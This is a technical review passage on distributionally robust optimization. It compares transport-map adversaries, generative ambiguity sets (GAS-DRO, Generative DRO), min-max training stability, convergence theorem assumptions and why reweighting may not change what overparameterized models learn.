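$$v_i \leftarrow v_i+\eta\left(\nabla_v\,\ell(\theta;v_i)-\frac{v_i-x_i}{\gamma}\right),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_i\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;v_i)$$

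where $\eta$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The copies move towards higher loss while the penalty pulls them back, and the learner trains on the copies. A network $T_\psi$ then takes a step to reduce the average of $\|T_\psi(x_i)-v_i\|^2$, so it learns to send each original point to its moved copy. It doesn't have to wait for the copies to settle.

The learner never trains on the network's output, so the network does not affect the learner, and any robustness comes from the ordinary Wasserstein penalty. The network is useful after training because it can move examples that were not in the training set.

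On a regression problem with 200 points, this method needed 751 gradient evaluations for the moving points. A method that fully solved each point's problem at every step needed 1,078 and reached the same solution. The convergence proof applies to the ideal map and does not account for the network or finite-sample error. It covers both large and small $\gamma$, but assumes that every point has a single best destination that gradient steps can approach. In the running example, this assumption fails once $\gamma$ reaches 0.5.

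### When the label stops being true

Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images. They moved each image in the 32-dimensional code space of a pretrained network, where distance reflects image content better than pixel distance does. Each class had its own map, and a moved image kept its label.

The loss for that label rises as the image comes to resemble another class. When Cheng and colleagues moved unseen test digits, those that changed most in each class became more like a different digit, according to the initial classifier. They call these deformations semantically meaningful. Such changes are useful in a stress test but may be harmful in training data, because a 4 that has turned into a 9 but is still labelled "4" is mislabelled.

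A one-dimensional case shows how this depends on the penalty. The true class is positive to the right of 0 and negative to the left, and the learner's loss on a positive example at $v$ is $\log(1+e^{-v})$. A positive example at $x=1$ then moves as follows.

| γ | New position | Is the positive label still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | On the boundary |
| 4 | −2.76 | No |

The original data had no wrong labels, but with $\gamma=4$ the adversary has produced a mislabeled example. A small enough $\gamma$ prevents this but also keeps the new examples close to the old ones, so copying labels is safest when the adversary adds the least to the original data.

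### A generative model's own training loss as the limit

GAS-DRO (DRO with a generative ambiguity set) did best in the electricity forecasts mentioned earlier. Its forerunner, from Wen and Yang's *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), used only diffusion models. Wen and Yang extended the idea to variational autoencoders (VAEs) in GAS-DRO, published in February 2026.

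The adversary is a generative model with parameters $\psi$, and the learner trains on what it generates:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}[\ell]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\psi)\le\epsilon$$

$J$ is the reconstruction loss from the model's ordinary training. For a diffusion model, training adds noise to real examples in many small steps, and the network learns to predict the noise. $J$ measures the error of those predictions. A VAE compresses each example into a short code and uses a decoder to rebuild the example from that code, so $J$ measures the error in the rebuilt example. The adversary may change the model as long as $J$ stays low enough.

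The limit on $J$ also limits a KL divergence. By definition,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\psi)=\mathbb{E}_p[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_p[\log q_\psi]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the adversary. The second, with its minus sign, is what these models reduce in training by minimizing an upper bound on it. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\psi)\le J(\psi)+R+C$$

where $R$ and $C$ don't depend on $\psi$ in this setup. For a well-designed diffusion model, $R$ is close to zero.

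This divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one that limits the adversary in parametric DRO, and the difference determines whether new examples are possible. Suppose there are only two possible photos, A and B, and the nominal distribution always gives A. The adversary gives B with probability $m$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=(1-m)\log(1-m)+m\log\frac{m}{0}=\infty,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\log\frac{1}{1-m}$$

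The second value is about 0.105 with $m=0.1$ and about 0.69 with $m=0.5$. A bound on $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ rules out B at any radius, while a bound on $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ allows a limited share of B.

The opposite holds when the adversary drops an example. If $p$ gives A and B equally often and $q$ gives only A, then $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\log 2$, but $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is infinite. GAS-DRO's adversary can add new examples but can't drop any part of the original data.

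The same calculation applies to labels. Let A be a picture of a 4 labelled "4", and B the same picture labelled "9". An adversary that only reweights data can amplify existing label noise, but it can never use B if the data is clean. If the adversary generates labels too, a $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ of 0.105 lets it mislabel 10% of the data in this way.

### Training the generator against the learner

To enforce the limit, Wen and Yang introduce a dual variable $\mu\ge0$, which acts as an adjustable price for reconstruction loss. The adversary maximizes

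$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}[\ell]-\mu\,J(\psi)$$

and after each round the price changes by

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\{\mu+\eta\,(J(\psi)-\epsilon),\,0\}$$

The penalty weight on the model's reconstruction error rises when the error exceeds its limit and falls when the error is below it. Parametric DRO's temperature $\tau$ has a similar role but stays fixed.

The first term of the objective is harder to improve, because changing $\psi$ changes which examples the model generates. Wen and Yang borrow a solution from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient:

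$$\nabla_\psi\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}\big[\ell\;\nabla_\psi\log q_\psi(\text{path})\big]$$

A path is the sequence of versions from pure noise to the finished example. The update makes paths that ended in high losses more likely. Every denoising step draws from a normal distribution, so the logarithm of a path's probability is an easily computed sum of squared distances. The update doesn't require the gradient of the learner's loss with respect to the example.

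The experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more stable variant. PPO draws paths from a reference model and multiplies each path's loss by the path's probability under the adversary divided by its probability under the reference. It clips this ratio to limit its effect. In the forecasting experiments, the reference was the pretrained diffusion model and the clipping parameter was 0.4. When the loss is positive, the adversary gains nothing by making a path more than 1.4 times as likely as it was under the pretrained model. Clipping thus discourages large departures from that model, in addition to the limit on $J$.

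To save computation, Wen and Yang adjusted only the last 15 of the 500 denoising steps and kept only those steps' terms in $J$. A standard diffusion network uses the same weights at every step, so changing them for the last 15 can also affect the other 485. Unless the pretrained model still runs those earlier steps, the shortened constraint doesn't account for any changes to them.

After each search for a worst case, the adversary generates a dataset, and the learner trains on it.

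### What the convergence theorems assume

The first theorem shows that after $K$ updates of the Lagrange multiplier, the adversary's average loss falls short of the best allowed value by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt K$. Its average reconstruction loss exceeds $\epsilon$ by at most another constant divided by $\sqrt K$.

The proof requires the adversary to find the exact maximum of its objective for every penalty weight. Wen and Yang state this in a step of the proof but don't list it among the theorem's assumptions. PPO updates to a large neural network don't guarantee this, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm in the experiments.

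A guarantee about averages can also hold when the adversary never produces a distribution close to the worst case. For example, with exact maximization, the earlier adversary that could only move the mean of a normal distribution would alternate between no shift and the largest shift it could express as the penalty on divergence rose and fell. This can give the right average loss and the right average divergence, although no single distribution resembles the hard bound's worst case, a shift of $\pm1$.

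The second theorem also covers the learner. If the learner's loss is bounded and smooth in $\theta$, training approaches a model, not necessarily the best one, at which the worst-case loss is nearly flat, up to the adversary's error and the error from generating a finite number of examples.

A corollary covers generators that can't express the true worst case. If some permitted setting of the generator comes within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of that worst case, the adversary's additional shortfall is at most $\Gamma$ times the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the input. The corollary treats the generator's limits only as a source of error and doesn't capture the possible benefit of restricting the adversary.

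### Results on electricity data and digits

For the electricity forecasts, Wen and Yang's learner was a small recurrent network trained on only 438 sequences. The table adds two methods that the earlier comparison left out: one that uses a Wasserstein ball around the raw data, and DRAGEN, which uses a Wasserstein ball in the code space of a VAE.

| Method | Average squared error | Highest error on any test set | Training time (seconds) |
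|---|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 |
| GAS-DRO, VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 |
| Parametric DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 |
| Ordinary training with diffusion examples | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 |
| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 |

Examples from a diffusion model with no adversary cut ERM's average error by about 40%. Adding the adversary cut the remaining error by another 40%, so generating new data accounts for much of the gain, but not all. DRAGEN and the VAE version of GAS-DRO both use a VAE, so the generator alone doesn't explain the difference in their error.

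The comparison with parametric DRO is less fair. Wen and Yang used the same diffusion model for parametric DRO and GAS-DRO, but parametric DRO needs the probability of each example, and this kind of diffusion model normally provides only a bound on that probability. They don't explain how they dealt with this.

Larger diffusion models did better. Reducing the network's width by a quarter raised the average error to 0.0171, and halving it raised the error to 0.0178. In the BiasedSST experiments, though, a smaller language model produced a more robust learner. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a wider diffusion model also describes the normal data better. The much smaller VAE had the lowest error on the hardest test set, so size isn't decisive here.

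GAS-DRO still had the lowest error when Wen and Yang corrupted the test data. With Gaussian noise, its average error was 0.0282, compared with 0.0338 for DRAGEN and 0.0547 for ERM. Replacing 30% of each sequence with a constant raised ERM's error to 0.0782 but GAS-DRO's only to 0.0174.

The forerunner paper reports the same average errors as the later paper, to four decimal places, for the new method, the KL ball, the Wasserstein ball and both kinds of ordinary training, so it isn't independent support for these results.

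In an image test, Wen and Yang trained a tiny classifier with eight hidden units on 4,096 digits from the MNIST dataset. They tested it on other MNIST digits, digits collected by the US Postal Service, and corrupted versions of both. Averaged over the eight test sets, GAS-DRO with a VAE reached 71.5% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for DRAGEN, 67.1% for the Wasserstein ball, 65.3% for the KL ball and 62.0% for ERM. On the clean postal digits, the most natural of the shifts tested, GAS-DRO scored 71.8% and ERM 60.2%. The two methods were almost equal on clean MNIST digits, with GAS-DRO at 85.3% and ERM at 85.6%. Wen and Yang don't report how much the results of either experiment vary between runs.

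The digit experiment creates each new digit by encoding a real training image, shifting its code slightly and decoding the result with the adversary's decoder. The new digit presumably takes the label of the original image, although the paper doesn't state this. If so, labels carry over as they do with a transport map, and the small shift helps keep them correct. The results don't show that the method could safely label digits sampled freely from the generator.

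### Is GAS-DRO the first of its kind?

Wen and Yang write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first work to model uncertainty sets in the parameter space of generative models. Taken at face value, this claim is hard to defend, because five years earlier Parametric DRO's uncertainty set already consisted of the distributions that a language model could express within a KL bound. Wen and Yang also made a similar claim for diffusion models in their 2025 paper.

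A footnote limits the claim to sets that constrain a model's parameters directly, without a traditional measure of the distance between distributions. GAS-DRO differs from parametric DRO in this respect, because its constraint is the model's own training loss. The contrast is weaker for the concrete algorithms, however, because according to the next footnote they use models whose training loss bounds a KL divergence, which is a traditional measure. That divergence is also the basis for the only formal argument that the adversary stays near the data. The new element is therefore a practical constraint that permits new examples, rather than the idea of letting a generative model define the set.

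### Does a low reconstruction loss guarantee realistic examples?

Wen and Yang argue that the limit on $J$ keeps generated distributions consistent with the training data. In the two-point example, this requires only that $q$ leave enough probability on A. If $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is at most 0.1, up to 9.5% of the generated examples can lie entirely outside the original distribution, and the divergence is the same whether those examples are plausible photos or static. Training the adversary to produce high losses favors whichever of these the learner handles worst.

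The way the models compute $J$ leads to the same conclusion. A diffusion model's loss measures the error of its predictions on noisy versions of real examples, and a VAE's loss measures how well its decoder reconstructs real examples from their codes. The adversary can therefore change the decoder's output for codes that real examples seldom produce with little effect on $J$, but the model may use those codes when it generates from scratch.

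The bound concerns the data distribution $p$, but the algorithm measures $J$ on the training set, which had 438 sequences in the electricity experiment. A large model could reconstruct those sequences well without learning what other plausible sequences look like.

So a low reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee realism. Other choices also help keep the examples plausible. The adversary starts from a model trained on real data and takes small steps, and raising a path's probability beyond the clipping limit doesn't improve its objective. The budget $\epsilon$ also needs tuning. The electricity error was lowest at $\epsilon=0.015$ and rose on either side, and Wen and Yang attribute the rise at larger values to training against irrelevant distributions. Their explanation implies that the constraint doesn't guarantee realistic examples at every budget.

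### Comparing samples instead of likelihoods (Generative DRO, 2026)

Zhang and colleagues also object that when a decision depends on its context, a low average reconstruction loss may hide a bad prediction for the current context. For example, a shop's generator that predicts tomorrow's demand from the last ten days of sales may have a low loss averaged over all past ten-day periods but predict badly for the current one. Their method, Generative DRO, instead compares the nominal and adversarial predictions for the current context. The labelling problem doesn't arise, because each generated outcome is a possible demand figure or pedestrian's path, and a decision can be scored against it directly.

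The nominal model can be any system that produces samples, including one that outsiders can query but not inspect. Only the adversary's outputs need to vary smoothly with its parameters, so that training can follow a gradient. The distance between the two models is the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport distance. For a coupling $\pi$, which specifies how much probability moves from each point of $P$ to each point of $Q$, let

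$$\mathrm{OT}_\lambda(P,Q)=\min_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi\|y-y'\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes Q)\Big\}$$

The second term, in which $P\otimes Q$ pairs points independently, spreads the movement over many pairs. This makes the result a smooth function of the sampled points. It also gives a distribution a nonzero distance from itself, which the Sinkhorn divergence removes by subtraction:

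$$S_\lambda(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\lambda(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\lambda(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\lambda(Q,Q)$$

Training draws a batch from each model and limits the divergence between the batches to a radius $\rho$. An adjustable penalty weight enforces the limit, as in GAS-DRO. Training updates the adversary's parameters to raise the average loss and the decision to lower it.

In the two-point example, this distance depends on what B is. Without smoothing, the transport cost of moving a share $m$ of the probability from A to B is $m$ times the squared distance between them. With $m=0.1$, the transport cost is 0.1 if B is 1 unit away and 10 if it is 10 units away, while $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is 0.105 in both cases. A nearby outcome can still be impossible, so the generator family has to rule out such outcomes.

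If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, no permitted adversary can change the average loss on $M$ samples by more than

$$L\sqrt{\rho+\lambda\log M}$$

This relates the radius to the loss. The theorem about the complete algorithm is weaker. It assumes that the loss is convex in the decision and, this time explicitly, that the adversary finds the exact maximum. Even then, the bound on how far the final decision falls short of the best one includes a term of $2L\sqrt{\rho+\lambda\log M}$ that further training doesn't remove. A decision that ignores the adversary and minimizes the average loss on the nominal samples already satisfies a bound of that size, which follows from applying the formula above to both that decision and the best robust one. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the extra term is unavoidable, but their theorem doesn't show that adversarial training helps.

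### Stock orders and a robot among pedestrians

The experiments give more reason to think it does. The first simulated a stock-ordering task with 20 products, in which the nominal generator could miss rare bursts of demand. Zhang and colleagues measured regret, the extra cost compared with a decision made from samples of the true demand distribution. They also adapted GAS-DRO to the task. The second experiment used real retail sales from the M5 forecasting competition, where only the cost can be measured because the true distribution is unknown.

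| Method | Simulated regret, common contexts | Simulated regret, rare contexts | M5 average cost | M5 average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal generator | 13.55 | 22.63 | 1,230 | 64.6 |
| KL reweighting | 28.44 | 26.63 | 1,459 | 71.3 |
| Wasserstein, free points | 13.74 | 18.41 | 1,213 | 66.4 |
| GAS-DRO | 8.22 | 15.89 | 1,712 | 86.4 |
| Generative DRO | 6.63 | 9.01 | 1,203 | 67.1 |

In the simulation, both methods that used a generator family beat the free Wasserstein adversary, and Generative DRO reduced regret in rare contexts by 60% compared with the nominal decision. On the M5 data, its advantage was much smaller, at 2.2% over the nominal decision and less than 1% over the free Wasserstein adversary.

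GAS-DRO had the highest cost on M5 because its orders were far too large. Its adversary may have generated implausibly high demand despite the limit on reconstruction loss. But Zhang and colleagues adapted the radius to each context for the other three robust methods, while they describe GAS-DRO's radius only as a multiple of the nominal generator's reconstruction loss. The poor result may instead reflect the choice of radius.

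The last experiment used SocialGAN, a pretrained generator of pedestrian movements that provides samples but no likelihoods. In each of 200 tasks, based on 50 recorded scenes, a robot had to plan a route to a goal. Each route was tested against the real pedestrian movements, and coming within half a metre of anyone counted as a collision.

| Method | Collisions | Near misses | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
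| Nominal generator | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| KL reweighting | 14 | 90 | 200 |
| Wasserstein, free points | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| Generative DRO | 11 | 55 | 195 |

Here the free Wasserstein adversary made the robot perform worse. It could move each simulated pedestrian's path in any direction, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this broke the patterns SocialGAN had learned about how people move around each other. The robot then planned for movements that people don't make, took distorted routes and collided more often. Of the results for generated examples, this one most clearly supports letting a generator family define the uncertainty set.

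The case for generating new examples is weaker on this task. KL reweighting avoided 8 collisions, compared with 11 for Generative DRO, and the robot reached every goal. With four tasks per scene, a difference of three collisions could easily be chance. The larger gap in near misses, 55 versus 90, is better evidence that the generated paths helped.

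## How training is kept stable, and how this narrows the uncertainty set

Whether the adversary reweights examples or generates them, training takes gradient steps on two models with opposing objectives. When only one model is trained, a small enough gradient step lowers its loss. With two, each model's step also changes the other's loss, so steps that would each help if the other model stayed fixed can together move both models further from the solution.

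### A game that gradient steps don't solve

The standard example gives each player a single number:

$$\min_x\;\max_y\; xy$$

The solution is $x=y=0$, where neither player gains by moving alone. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, $x$ becomes $x-0.1y$ and $y$ becomes $y+0.1x$, so the squared distance from the solution becomes

$$(x-0.1y)^2+(y+0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$$

The distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ per step, or about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't reverse it. If the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$, they circle the solution forever without getting closer.

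Subtracting $(\tau/2)y^2$ from the objective, with $\tau=0.5$, penalizes the adversary for large values of $y$, and the players spiral inwards. The distance shrinks by about 2% per step on average, to roughly a billionth of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

The penalty must be strong enough for the step size. The table also includes an adversary that finds its exact maximizer, $y=x/\tau$, before every learner step.

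| Penalty τ | Change in distance per step, one step each | Change per learner step, adversary finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5% | No maximum exists |
| 0.04 | +0.3% | +50% |
| 0.08 | +0.1% | −75% |
| 0.5 | −2% | −20% |

When the penalty is very weak, a small change in $x$ moves the best $y$ a long way, and the learner overshoots. Something similar may have happened in the 2022 toy problem of Michel and colleagues, where taking 100 adversary steps per learner step prevented convergence even though both models were linear.

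When both players take single steps, $\tau$ must exceed the learner's step size for training to converge. The adversary's step size doesn't affect this condition unless it is very large. A learner with a step size of 0.01 would therefore converge even at $\tau=0.04$. This is the basic reason for using separate learning rates and giving the learner the smaller one.

### From the toy game to the KL penalty

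The KL penalty plays the same role as $(\tau/2)y^2$. If the adversary can choose each weight freely, the term $-\tau\,r\log r$ makes the objective concave in the weights, so any set of losses has a single best weighting. When a network produces the weights, the objective need not be concave in the network's parameters. For example, the earlier adversary that could only move the mean of a normal distribution diverged to infinity at any temperature below 2, despite its KL penalty.

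The toy game also doesn't show that the penalty can change the solution, because its solution is zero with or without one. If the game uses $x(y-3)$ instead of $xy$, the solution without a penalty is $x=0$, $y=3$. With the penalty at $\tau=0.5$, the players settle at $x=1.5$, $y=3$, so training is stable but produces a different model. The toy game also has no sampling noise and only one solution, whereas a game between two networks can have many solutions or none.

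A hard limit stabilizes training less than a penalty does. If $y$ must stay between −1 and 1, neither variable can diverge, but $x$ keeps swinging between about −1.1 and 1.1. In the 2021 toy problem of Michel and colleagues, the KL limit likewise stopped the divergence, but results still varied widely between runs.

### How the methods compare

The table below includes a newer method for training a transport map. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces* (Zhu, Zhu and Xie, 2026) updates the map with a "proximal" step, which penalizes the adversary for moving away from its previous distribution as well as from the data.

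| Method | Adversary | Its inputs | Constraint | Update schedule | Normalization | Final model chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARL | Linear function | Features, label | Function class; half the weight stays on the original data | In turn | Dataset or batch | Overall AUC |
| Parametric DRO | Language model | Text, label | KL penalty, with the divergence reversed | Simultaneous, separate learning rates | Running average over batches | Greedy-Minmax |
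| RP-DRO | Network, usually the learner's type | Input, label | KL penalty | Simultaneous, same learning rate | Batch | Greedy-Minmax |
| BR-DRO | Linear function or small network | Learner's features, label | Complexity penalty; weights from 0 to 1 | In turn, one step each | None; a loss threshold instead | Worst-group accuracy |
| AGRO | Small network | Two representations, label, held-out predictions | Number of groups; fraction α | Long rounds, opponent frozen | Group probabilities sum to 1 | Accuracy on the groups found |
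| Zhu and colleagues | Neural transport map | Data point | Wasserstein penalty | One proximal step per learner step | Not needed | Fixed number of steps |
| GAS-DRO | Diffusion model or VAE | Noise or codes | Reconstruction loss; clipping | Search for the worst case, then train the learner | Not needed | – |

The entries under "constraint" appear in or near the papers' definitions of the uncertainty set. Most of the entries under "update schedule" and "normalization" do not, although they also affect which distributions the learner is trained on.

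### Stabilizers that restrict the adversary

Consider the adversary's learning rate. If its gradient never has a length above $G$, then $T$ steps of size $\lambda$ can move its parameters at most

$$\lambda\,T\,G$$

from where they started. Parametric DRO starts with every weight equal to 1, so this distance works like a radius around the training data. After 10,000 steps it is at most $0.1G$ with $\lambda=10^{-5}$ and $10G$ with $\lambda=10^{-3}$.

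On BiasedSST, the middle value had an even larger lead when Michel and colleagues used Greedy-Minmax stopping instead of group labels. Worst-group validation accuracy was 28.6% at $10^{-5}$, 44.7% at $10^{-4}$ and 25.6% at $10^{-3}$, with a standard deviation of about 3 points at the middle value and over 10 at the other two. A radius that goes from too small to too large would produce this pattern, but so would a fast adversary that destabilizes training.

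We can calculate the effect of an unfinished search in the earlier example with 100 points. Suppose the learner stays fixed and the region-based adversary has one adjustable score for the minority region, starts from uniform weights and takes gradient steps of size 1 at $\tau=1$.

| Adversary steps | Minority's share of the weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.60 |
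| 5 | 18% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.86 |
| Finished | 35% | 0.97 |

If the learner starts to improve on the minority after the adversary's first few steps, the weights never get near 35%. The uncertainty set formally includes that distribution, but the learner never trains on it.

Freezing the adversary narrows the uncertainty set further. In AGRO's last stage, the learner trains only on mixtures of the groups already found. Paranjape and colleagues also rank the groups by moving averages of their losses, which steadies the ranking but delays the response to a new failure. An average that keeps 90% of its old value at each batch reflects only 65% of a sudden change after ten batches.

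Just Train Twice is the extreme case. Its second stage uses fixed weights, so the uncertainty set contains a single distribution and there is no adversarial game that could become unstable.

Smaller design choices also stabilize training and narrow the uncertainty set. Normalizing the weights within small batches pulls them towards uniform. ARL adds 1 to every example's weight, which guarantees each example at least half the share it would have under uniform weighting. In BR-DRO, the learner uses the weights that the adversary assigned in the previous round, so the weights lag slightly behind the learner's current losses.

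### Stabilizers that don't

Some stabilizers don't narrow the uncertainty set. Lahoti and colleagues require nonnegative weights because a negative weight would reward the learner for raising its loss, which can make training unstable. This requirement excludes no real distribution, since probabilities can't be negative.

The extragradient method is a more interesting case. Each player first takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial point, and then uses those gradients to move from the original point. In the game $xy$ with steps of 0.1, this gives

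$$x\leftarrow 0.99x-0.1y,\qquad y\leftarrow 0.99y+0.1x$$

After 1,000 steps, the distance has fallen to about 0.7% of its starting value, with no penalty and no change to the solution. The method requires a second gradient calculation at every step. In their survey of earlier work, Cheng and colleagues report that it has the best possible convergence rate when the objective is convex for the learner and concave for the adversary. None of the methods in the table uses it.

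The proximal step of Zhu and colleagues is also less restrictive than an ordinary penalty. Its penalty term, meant to prevent large jumps between updates, disappears once the distribution stops moving, so it slows the adversary without changing where a completed search ends. In a two-dimensional test, the step helped the neural map find several separate clusters of hard examples, like methods that move each sample individually. But the faster version in the table takes only one such step per learner step, so its search is unfinished too.

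Training can therefore be stable without narrowing the uncertainty set, but a wider set may not help. If a large adversary avoids noisy labels only because its search is incomplete, a better optimizer could make the learner worse. Training RP-DRO with extragradient steps on noisy data would test this.

### What the convergence theorems need

Theory mostly recommends a faster or better-trained adversary, but extra adversary steps hurt worst-group accuracy in experiments. Both results can hold because the theory is about solving the game between model and adversary, and the groups used to measure accuracy aren't part of that game's definition. If the uncertainty set includes distributions with many wrong labels, solving the game more exactly doesn't necessarily improve worst-group accuracy.

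The survey by Cheng and colleagues shows how much these theorems depend on the penalty's curvature. The usual target is an $\varepsilon$-stationary point, where the relevant gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$. If the adversary's problem is strongly concave (it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), gradient steps for both players reach such a point in on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations. If it is only concave, as in the game $xy$, the plain method can oscillate. Smaller steps fix this but raise the bound to $\varepsilon^{-6}$, which smoothing techniques reduce to $\varepsilon^{-4}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and constants ignored, these bounds are $10^4$, $10^{12}$ and $10^8$ iterations.

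This curvature can require a small uncertainty set. For a transport map, $\gamma$ must be below $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is an upper bound on how strongly the loss curves upwards as a point moves. With a loss of $x^2$, $\rho$ is 2, so $\gamma$ must be below 0.5, the limit found earlier. Cheng and colleagues note that methods limited to small $\gamma$ can handle only small perturbations of the data. Zhu and colleagues likewise prove that the adversary's search converges quickly only for a strong enough penalty.

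Many theorems replace concavity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires that

$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla_\psi J\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\big(\max J - J\big)$$

for some $\mu>0$, where $J$ is the adversary's objective. The surface may be uneven, but the gradient can vanish only at a global maximum. This condition is easier to satisfy than strong concavity, but nothing guarantees that an arbitrary neural adversary meets it. Even when it holds, the plain method with noisy gradients is not the best available, as the title of *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) states.

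Separate learning rates don't remove these assumptions. *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (2025) reports that separate rates work better in practice, but the best results it cites for the final iterate, as opposed to an average over training, need conditions such as PL for both players. Those results also assume that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) places games without such assumptions, even in only two dimensions, among problems for which no efficient general algorithm is known.

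### When limiting the adversary removes the equilibrium

Michel and colleagues warn that a game between two networks may have no equilibrium at all. Limiting the adversary can be the cause.

Suppose a shop's order and the demand it faces differ from their usual levels by $x$ and $y$, both between −1 and 1, and the cost is $(x-y)^2$. If the adversary may choose any distribution of demand, it can put half the probability on −1 and half on 1. The expected cost is then $1+x^2$, so the shop's best order is $x=0$. At $x=0$, no other distribution gives a higher expected cost, so this is an equilibrium.

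If the adversary can choose only the centre $y$ of a normal distribution with a fixed width, the expected cost is $(x-y)^2$ plus a constant, and the equilibrium disappears. The shop gains by moving $x$ towards $y$ whenever the two differ, and the adversary gains by moving $y$ away whenever they match. The equilibrium needs a mixture of two normal distributions, but this family contains only single ones.

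Gradient training can still converge. Starting from an order of $x=0.5$ and demand of $y=0.3$, with equal step sizes, both fall together until $y$ reaches −1, and $x$ then catches up. At $x=y=-1$ both gradients are zero. The cost, ignoring the constant, is also zero, so the run looks like a success. But if demand moves to 1, the cost is 4, whereas an order of $x=0$ would never have cost more than 1.

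An adversary that weights fixed regions doesn't have this problem, because any mixture of two such weightings is also such a weighting. Both gradients can also be zero at a point that isn't an equilibrium, as in the shop example, so a stationary point alone doesn't establish robustness. Zhu and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point of the worst-case loss itself, but they assume that the adversary gets within a fixed error of its global maximum at every step, and the shop's adversary is far from its maximum.

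### The missing upper bound

DRO's upper bound needs the true maximum over the set. A trained adversary $\hat q$ gives only a lower bound on that maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat q}[\ell]\;\le\;\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$$

Finding a distribution with a high loss proves that the learner has a weakness, but a failed search doesn't rule one out, because the search may have stopped early or got stuck.

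Suppose the set in the 100-point example contains all region-based weightings with a divergence of at most 0.23. The adversary that stopped after five steps reaches a loss of 0.71. If the minority later makes up 35% of the data, which this set allows, the loss is 0.97.

Minmax stopping has the same limitation because it takes the maximum only over saved adversaries. Under the greedy version, the newest learner hasn't been tested against any adversary trained after it, so its score may look better than it should. The rule can still be useful for ranking models, but its score isn't a certificate of robustness.

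For adversaries that only reweight data, the free adversary's formula can supply the missing bound. No weighting can beat the free adversary's penalized value, so for any $\tau>0$ and any weighting with a divergence of at most $\kappa$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\;\le\;\tau\kappa+\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]$$

This requires only the learner's losses, not a second network. In the example, the best choice of $\tau$ gives a bound of about 1.34, well above the true worst case of 0.97, because the formula also allows for extra weight on the mislabelled points, which the region-based adversary can't single out. A bound computed on a sample also has sampling error. The bound doesn't cover adversaries that generate new inputs, because their distributions can have an infinite divergence from the data.

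## Whether reweighting changes what a large network learns

All the reweighting methods assume that the weights affect what the learner learns. When a large network fits every training example perfectly, its loss on each one is zero, so its weighted loss is zero whatever the weights. A region-based adversary, a KL ball and ERM therefore all give that network the same loss as another perfect fit that does better on new minority examples.

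Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) formalized this worry as a theorem in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They define generalized reweighting as any method that gives each training example a weight at each step and lowers the weighted average loss. The weights may change between steps and be chosen in any way. The class includes Group DRO and CVaR, and the definition also fits ARL, parametric DRO, RP-DRO, BR-DRO and AGRO.

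### The proof for linear regression

Take a linear model that predicts $\theta\cdot x$, with a squared loss and more parameters than examples. Assume that no training input is a combination of the others. With weights $q_i$, a gradient step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Each step adds some multiple of each $x_i$, so if training starts from zero, $\theta$ always has the form $\sum_i c_i x_i$. The weights change the coefficients $c_i$ but can't move $\theta$ outside the span of the data.

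Fitting all the examples exactly gives $n$ equations for the $n$ coefficients, and these have a single solution. If the training error goes to zero, every choice of weights leads there. This solution is also the exact fit with the smallest norm. Any other exact fit is $\theta+v$ with $v\cdot x_i=0$ for all $i$, so $v$ is perpendicular to $\theta$ and

$$\|\theta+v\|^2=\|\theta\|^2+\|v\|^2$$

Zhai and colleagues prove that the training error goes to zero if the steps are small and each example's weight settles at a positive value. They checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed group weights and Group DRO all converged to the same values for the model's 784 parameters.

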